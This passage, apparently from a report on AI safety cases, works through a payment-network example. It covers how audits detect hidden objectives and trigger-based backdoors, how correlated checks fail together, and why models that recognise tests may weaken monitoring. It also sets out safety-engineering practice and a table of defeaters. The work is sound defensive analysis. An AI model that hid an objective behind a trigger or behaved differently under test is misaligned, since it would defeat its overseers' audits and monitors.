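Combining audits can give more assurance than a single audit. If two audits each find 80 percent of hidden objectives and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 4 percent. If both find nothing, the chance that the system has a hidden objective is about 0.5 percent. A third clean result from another such audit lowers it to about 0.1 percent. But a second audit adds nothing if it misses exactly the objectives that the first one missed.

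Real audits probably fall between these two cases. Suppose that 10 of every 100 hidden objectives depend on a trigger that no audit will ever try, and that each audit finds 80 of the other 90. Each audit still catches 80 percent overall. Two clean results now leave about a 1.3 percent chance of a hidden objective, and a third barely lowers it.

There are good reasons to expect different checks to fail together. If the trigger phrase never appears in the sample of invoices, then behavioural tests, interchange interventions and a feature dictionary trained on those invoices can all miss it. A model that recognises tests may affect every check that relies on its behaviour. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports the company's concern that models may understand their monitoring better than researchers believe, which would weaken both tests and monitoring.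 In the August report, one mistake about covert capabilities would undermine several claims, however much evidence supports each.

Checks are more likely to fail independently when they use different information. Searching the training data for odd phrases doesn't require anyone to guess the trigger, and an employee who phones the supplier before a large payment doesn't rely on the network. A safety case should therefore explain what could make two of its checks fail together, preferably with results from running both on model organisms.

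### What older industries would ask for

Feakins and colleagues describe established safety practice as a process that begins with identifying hazards, before anyone writes the argument. Developers then try to eliminate each hazard, reduce the likelihood or severity of those that remain, and keep a log of what they did. A named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The process continues until the system goes out of use. Without this process, a safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document used to rubber-stamp a decision already made.

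The free-text note given to the payment network is a hazard because it could carry a trigger. If the company can do without the note, it should remove it before anyone spends months showing that the network ignores it. Otherwise, it could pass on only a few fixed options. It makes sense to analyse what remains only after one of these changes.

Under UK safety regulation, risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means that a risk owner may stop reducing a risk when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. An assessor with a well-tested high-level model and a large residual would have to explain why worst-case proofs, simpler training or better monitoring would be disproportionate. For a large language model, the assessor could honestly answer that nobody knows how to do it yet, but the owner would still have a large risk to accept. Feakins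 and colleagues point out that even a negligible probability of existential catastrophe seems to imply an unlimited risk, and they offer this standard as a way to reach a decision at all.

Their approach also requires evidence from development. For a hidden objective, this could include records of what the training data contained, which behaviour training rewarded, and why the developers expected their methods to make such an objective less likely. Such evidence can lower the prior in the calculation above, which auditing cannot do.

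### Which claims the evidence could support

The three strengths of claim need quite different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it would need | Where it seems attainable |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden objective exists | An exact definition of a hidden objective, and a proof for every possible input with the residual at its worst | Systems simple enough to replace with their explanation |
| No hidden objective affects behaviour in a stated use | Proof or exhaustive checks for every input the use allows, and controls that keep other inputs out | Narrow systems with fixed inputs and harms that people can define exactly |
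| The chance of serious harm is below a stated figure | A prior, a tested catch rate, failure rates for other safeguards, and evidence of how often they fail together | Some broader systems, if the figure is not very strict |

The bottom row suits current evidence best, because it lets other safeguards make up for a weak audit. Suppose the payment network has passed the audit that finds 80 percent of hidden objectives. Suppose also that a network with a hidden objective would attempt one large wrongful payment a year, and that an employee who countersigns large payments stops 99 percent of these attempts. The yearly chance of a loss from a hidden objective is then the 2.3 percent chance that the network has one, multiplied by the 1 percent chance that the employee misses the attempt, or about one in 4,400. This is still above the limit of one in 10,000, and it doesn't count mistakes unrelated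 to a hidden objective. To meet the limit, the employee would have to miss fewer than one attempt in 230, or fewer than one in 650 if the network had passed only the weaker audit.

Simulation contributes modestly to this figure. It can raise the catch rate for objectives that appear in the high-level model and show the company which payments most need a second check. It contributes more to the claim in the middle row. If researchers can prove that the network follows the rule on every invoice the form allows, an assessor who understands the rule understands everything about the network's decisions that matters for that use.

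### Defeaters for an argument from simulation

Whichever claim its authors choose, they will have to answer at least these defeaters or record them as remaining risk:

| Reason for doubt | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| The alignment map, not the network, does the calculation | The same search fails on a network with random weights, and deleting the supposed variable damages performance |
| Another description fits the tests equally well | The rival descriptions agree on every decision that could cause harm |
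| The assessor worked through only some cases | A solver checks an exactly defined property over all inputs to the high-level model |
| A variable has a misleading name | Interventions on inputs where the plausible names would predict different results |
| Harmless-looking rules add up to a bad objective | A comparison of the model's decisions with facts outside it, such as who receives the money |
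| The assessor wouldn't recognise a hidden objective | Blind trials with faithful models, some with planted objectives and some without |
| The residual contains a trigger | A worst-case bound, removal of the residual, or a monitor with a known miss rate |
| Training has moved a mechanism out of the description | Good results on tests that the developers never used in training |
| Several checks share a blind spot | Evidence that they catch different flaws, or a safeguard that doesn't depend on the network |
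| The system can cause serious harm without a hidden objective | A separate analysis of mistakes, misuse and failures in connected systems |
| The network or its use has changed | Stated conditions for withdrawing the case, and someone responsible for checking them |

The payment company could answer most of these doubts with enough work, particularly if it removes the note and pays only a fixed list of suppliers. For a general-purpose language model, nobody can yet fully answer the doubts about recognition or about triggers in the residual. A developer releasing such a model on this argument would have to record both as remaining risks, name the person who accepts them, and explain which other safeguards make them tolerable.
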